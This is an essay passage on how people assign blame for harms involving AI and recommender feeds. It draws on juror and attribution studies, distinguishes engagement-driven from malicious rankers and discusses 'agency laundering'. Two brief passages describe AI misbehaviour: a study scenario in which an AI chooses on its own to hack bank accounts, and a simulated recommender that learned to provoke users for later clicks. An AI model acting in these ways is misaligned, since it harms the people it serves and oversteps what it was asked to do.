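What a system does seems to affect blame more than how people describe it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the user at 50 and the AI at 74. In a further experiment that added the AI's developer to the story, participants judged the developer an important cause and the user a lesser one, but still blamed the AI.

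Studies have found mixed effects of using AI on how responsible people are considered for the outcome. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people judging a legal decision rated the human's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 when the AI had played a small part and 3.9 when it had played a large one. But in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, managers felt more responsible for ethically questionable marketing decisions when AI was involved. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, which covered four countries, British participants blamed people more for a harmful text if they had used a language model to write it.

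A court cannot make software pay, so someone else has to take on any blame people assign to it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving AI and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

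About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed it, some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both when participants assigned blame again without the AI. One participant first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the same person gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. Where the law reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, this change would cost the victim $15,000 of every $100,000.

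Much of the shift is less dramatic, because everyone's share grows if a participant scales up the remaining shares to make 100%. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without the new information, so some participants may also have changed their minds just because the researchers asked them twice. Participants who attributed more of a mind to everyday AI systems were hardly more likely to blame the AI in these cases.

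With a feed, this blame could fall on the viewer or a young viewer's parents. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* cites social media as a precedent for treating a product's harms as a problem with individual users.

### The wish to punish the machine

Some people want to punish the machine itself. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review the limited research on this in *Till I can get my satisfaction*. In experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish the systems. Yet most would not grant an AI the assets or independence that punishment seems to require, and they doubted that punishment would work as retribution or as a deterrent. In an earlier experiment, people who learned that a computer program had cheated them when dividing money gave up some of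 their own reward to reduce the program's share, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

People also blame machines by much the same standards they apply to humans. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied harms in which a human and a machine had each acted independently. In two of their three studies, breaking a norm increased blame as much for machines as for humans.

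Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain angry because the law punishes a company when they wanted the AI punished. They take this wish seriously because lingering anger is a harm too. But a company could easily satisfy the wish by announcing that it had deleted a harmful ranking model, and then train another on the same data with the same objective. The new model would probably recommend much the same things.

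### Two forecasts for the same change of weights

Calling a system malicious implies that it will look for another way to do harm when the first one fails, as a person who wants to do harm would. An engagement ranker will drop harmful material when that material stops earning engagement. The two predictions therefore differ when a company changes the ranker's weights.

Suppose a feed scores each clip as the probability that the viewer finishes it plus *w* times the probability that he replies, and the company cuts *w* from 5 to 1. Suppose also that we could measure how much each clip harms this viewer, from 0 to 6. An engagement ranker uses the score alone and ignores harm. A malicious ranker also has to keep viewers watching, so it uses the same score but adds 0.05 for each point of harm.

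| Clip | P(finish) | P(reply) | Harm | Engagement ranker, *w* = 5 | Engagement ranker, *w* = 1 | Malicious ranker, *w* = 5 | Malicious ranker, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirade against immigrants | 0.30 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Row about a referee | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Advice on knee injuries | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
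| "Nobody will ever love you" | 0.25 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Before the change, both rankers put the tirade first. After it, the engagement ranker puts the knee advice first, while the malicious ranker keeps the tirade at the top and moves the clip about being unlovable from third place to second. The engagement ranker puts that clip last both times, because few viewers keep watching it and few reply.

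In general, if E is a clip's engagement score, *h* its harm and λ the value the malicious ranker places on each point of harm, the engagement ranker prefers a harmful clip to a harmless one only when

E(harmful) > E(harmless)

and the malicious ranker prefers it whenever

E(harmful) + λ*h* > E(harmless).

A recommender that ranks clips by engagement alone and one that also gives weight to harm will choose differently only when the harmful clip earns less engagement than the harmless one and the weight on harm is enough to make up the difference. We can therefore tell them apart only in cases where doing harm reduces engagement. An angry clip at the top of a feed that rewards replies fits both descriptions equally well.

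The limited evidence fits a system that ranks content by engagement. Facebook's users saw less disturbing content after the company stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts. When automated accounts on YouTube switched from extremist videos to moderate ones, their recommendations soon shifted too, whereas a system with the goal of keeping users extreme would have kept steering them back to extremist videos.

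Harm that continues after a ranker's weights change does not prove malice, though. If harsh clips also hold people's attention, an engagement ranker will keep showing them for their watch time. A system that learns from long-term reward may find a new way to keep people watching that may be no better for them. Uploaders also adapt. A recruiter who loses reach when replies count for less can write new titles or ask followers to share the link. Because he keeps trying, the feed will seem as persistent as a malicious one. A forecast that assumes malice will then correctly predict his behavior, even if it is wrong about the ranker.

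### Looking for a villain or for a fault

People who believe a feed is malicious will want to remove the culprit, perhaps by deleting the model, banning the app or dismissing an executive. If they think it is badly built, they will look for one of three faults, each of which needs a different repair.

- **The objective** rewards the wrong thing, as a heavy weight on replies does. The repair is to change the weight and measure what happens to the feed.
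- **A feedback path** turns a small effect into a lasting one, as seems to have happened with the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform. To repair this, engineers could have excluded responses to the reminders from the training data.
- **A constraint is missing.** Nothing limits how far the system may move a person, or how much of one kind of material it may show him in a night. The repair is a limit that engagement cannot buy off.

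Removing the algorithm blamed for a harm may not be enough to undo the harm. People who switched off X's algorithm probably still followed accounts it had shown them, so users who wanted to undo its influence might also have to review whom they follow.

It is sometimes right to look for someone to blame. When a network of fake pages is deliberately spreading lies, adjusting ranking weights may only lead its operators to change tactics, while removing the pages stops them at least for a while. A company can also use technical language to avoid a decision. When Facebook weakened the proposal to limit hyperactive users, its staff had already found a fault and a way to fix it, so any remaining obstacle was a disagreement among people about the value of the fix.

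### What refusing the language costs

Critics of anthropomorphic talk often reply that an algorithm has no malice and only predicts clicks. This is usually true, but listeners may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. People rarely make this mistake about floods or faulty brakes. It is easier to make about a feed because the accusation was about motive, so disproving the motive can seem to show that the feed does no harm. None of the experiments on wording tested whether listeners draw this conclusion.

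In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the articles about catastrophe did change readers' opinions, and the researchers suggest that a text's claims may matter more than its style. But they left the human-like language in those articles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plainly worded warning would have worked as well.

Blaming an algorithm can also hide the company's responsibility when nobody calls the algorithm malicious. In December 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors at Stanford's medical centre were on the list for its first Covid vaccines. Joo recounts that the centre's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Their explanation left out the people who had designed and approved the algorithm. Some philosophers call it "agency laundering" when a person or organisation uses an algorithm to distance itself from something it is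 responsible for. Ungless and colleagues count Air Canada's defence of its chatbot as a failed attempt at this, since the airline was ruled to be as responsible for what the chatbot told customers as for its website.

Words like "decided" can have the same effect. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* contrasts saying that a system "decided" with saying that a company configured, tested and deployed a model whose limits it knew. *Rethinking personhood and agency* adds that users may excuse a harmful outcome because "the system decided". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) raises the concern that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it.

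Mechanical language does not solve the problem of blame unless it names a person or company. The tool version of the Dr. A.I. story includes the words "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure for a common cold was generated", which mention no person. The plain texts that Hou and colleagues wrote about recommender systems do name companies, as in "companies use them to strongly influence what you buy".

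Finally, talk of goals is sometimes the best way to predict a system. Someone who thought of the program in the user-tampering simulation as a click predictor would be puzzled by the phase when it showed people articles they rarely clicked on. "It is provoking them because it wants more clicks later" explains that phase and predicts the next one. This explanation attributes a goal and a plan to the program, and the experiments with fixed outcomes show how to check such a claim. It doesn't attribute ill will, which would make the prediction worse, since the program left the centrist users alone.

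### Hanlon's razor and "competence, not malice"

People in these arguments often cite Hanlon's razor, which is usually credited to Robert J. Hanlon. It is the advice never to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. This is a good starting point for judging organisations, which make mistakes much more often than they plot. The bedtime reminders were almost certainly a mistake rather than a plot.

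Hanlon's razor offers only two explanations, malice and stupidity, but the most common explanation for a harmful feed may be neither. A company that knowingly keeps a harmful feature because it is profitable is not stupid, and it may not be malicious. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before any warning there is a 90% chance that a harmful feature is a mistake, a 9% chance that managers are indifferent to the harm and a 1% chance that they want it. After each warning, managers who made a mistake keep the feature 20% of the time, and indifferent or malicious managers keep it 90% of the time.

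| Explanation | Before any warning | After three ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 90% | 9% |
| Indifference | 9% | 82% |
| Malice | 1% | 9% |

Three ignored warnings make a mistake unlikely, so we should no longer use the razor to excuse the company. They also make malice nine times as likely as before. But indifference is still nine times as likely as malice, because indifferent and malicious managers respond to warnings in the same way. To tell them apart, we would need evidence on something they would do differently, such as keeping the feature after it starts to lose money. The razor is also unreliable for judging people who know about it, since a propagandist would want to seem foolish rather than malicious.

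The other saying comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote in 2015 that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". He meant that a very capable system will achieve its goals, and that people will suffer if those goals conflict with their own. His point corrects the idea that a machine must hate people to harm them, and it is a fairly good description of the program that learned to provoke simulated users.

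The saying that the risk of AI is competence rather than malice fits today's feeds imperfectly, since they predict individuals poorly. Some of the harm comes from incompetence, as when a ranker cannot tell an angry reply from an interested one. The saying also leaves out malicious people, who can do more with a competent recommender. And talk of "competence" can flatter a company that would rather discuss the frightening power of its technology than explain why it kept a particular ranking weight.

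### Five sentences restated

Complaints about malicious algorithms often contain a checkable claim. The table restates five common complaints as claims of this kind. Some would be false for a particular feed, but it would be clear what was false about them.

| What people say | A claim that someone could check | Evidence needed | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wants to radicalise you." | The system shows harsher clips because people whose views have shifted watch more later. | Whether training or product tests reward later visits, and whether a copy trained on simulated users whose views cannot respond to clips stops showing harsh ones at a cost in immediate watch time | The engineers who set the training objective, and regulators with access to the system |
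| "It feeds on anger." | Angry posts rank higher than they would if replies counted for less. | An experiment that lowers the reply weight for a random group of users and changes nothing else | Whoever sets the weights |
| "It knows your weak spots." | The system uses signs of distress or loneliness to choose what a person sees. | A list of the model's inputs, and a comparison of its recommendations with and without those signals | The company's data and privacy staff, and data protection authorities |
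| "The algorithm decided to show him that." | The clip reached him because of a ranking rule that particular people had approved. | The clip's score and its parts, and records of who changed the rule, when and why | The managers who approve changes, and auditors or courts that can demand the records |
| "It doesn't care who gets hurt." | Nothing in the ranking lowers a clip's score when it harms the people who like it. | The full list of penalties and limits, and tests on viewers who would never report the clip | Executives who can add a limit, and lawmakers who can require one |
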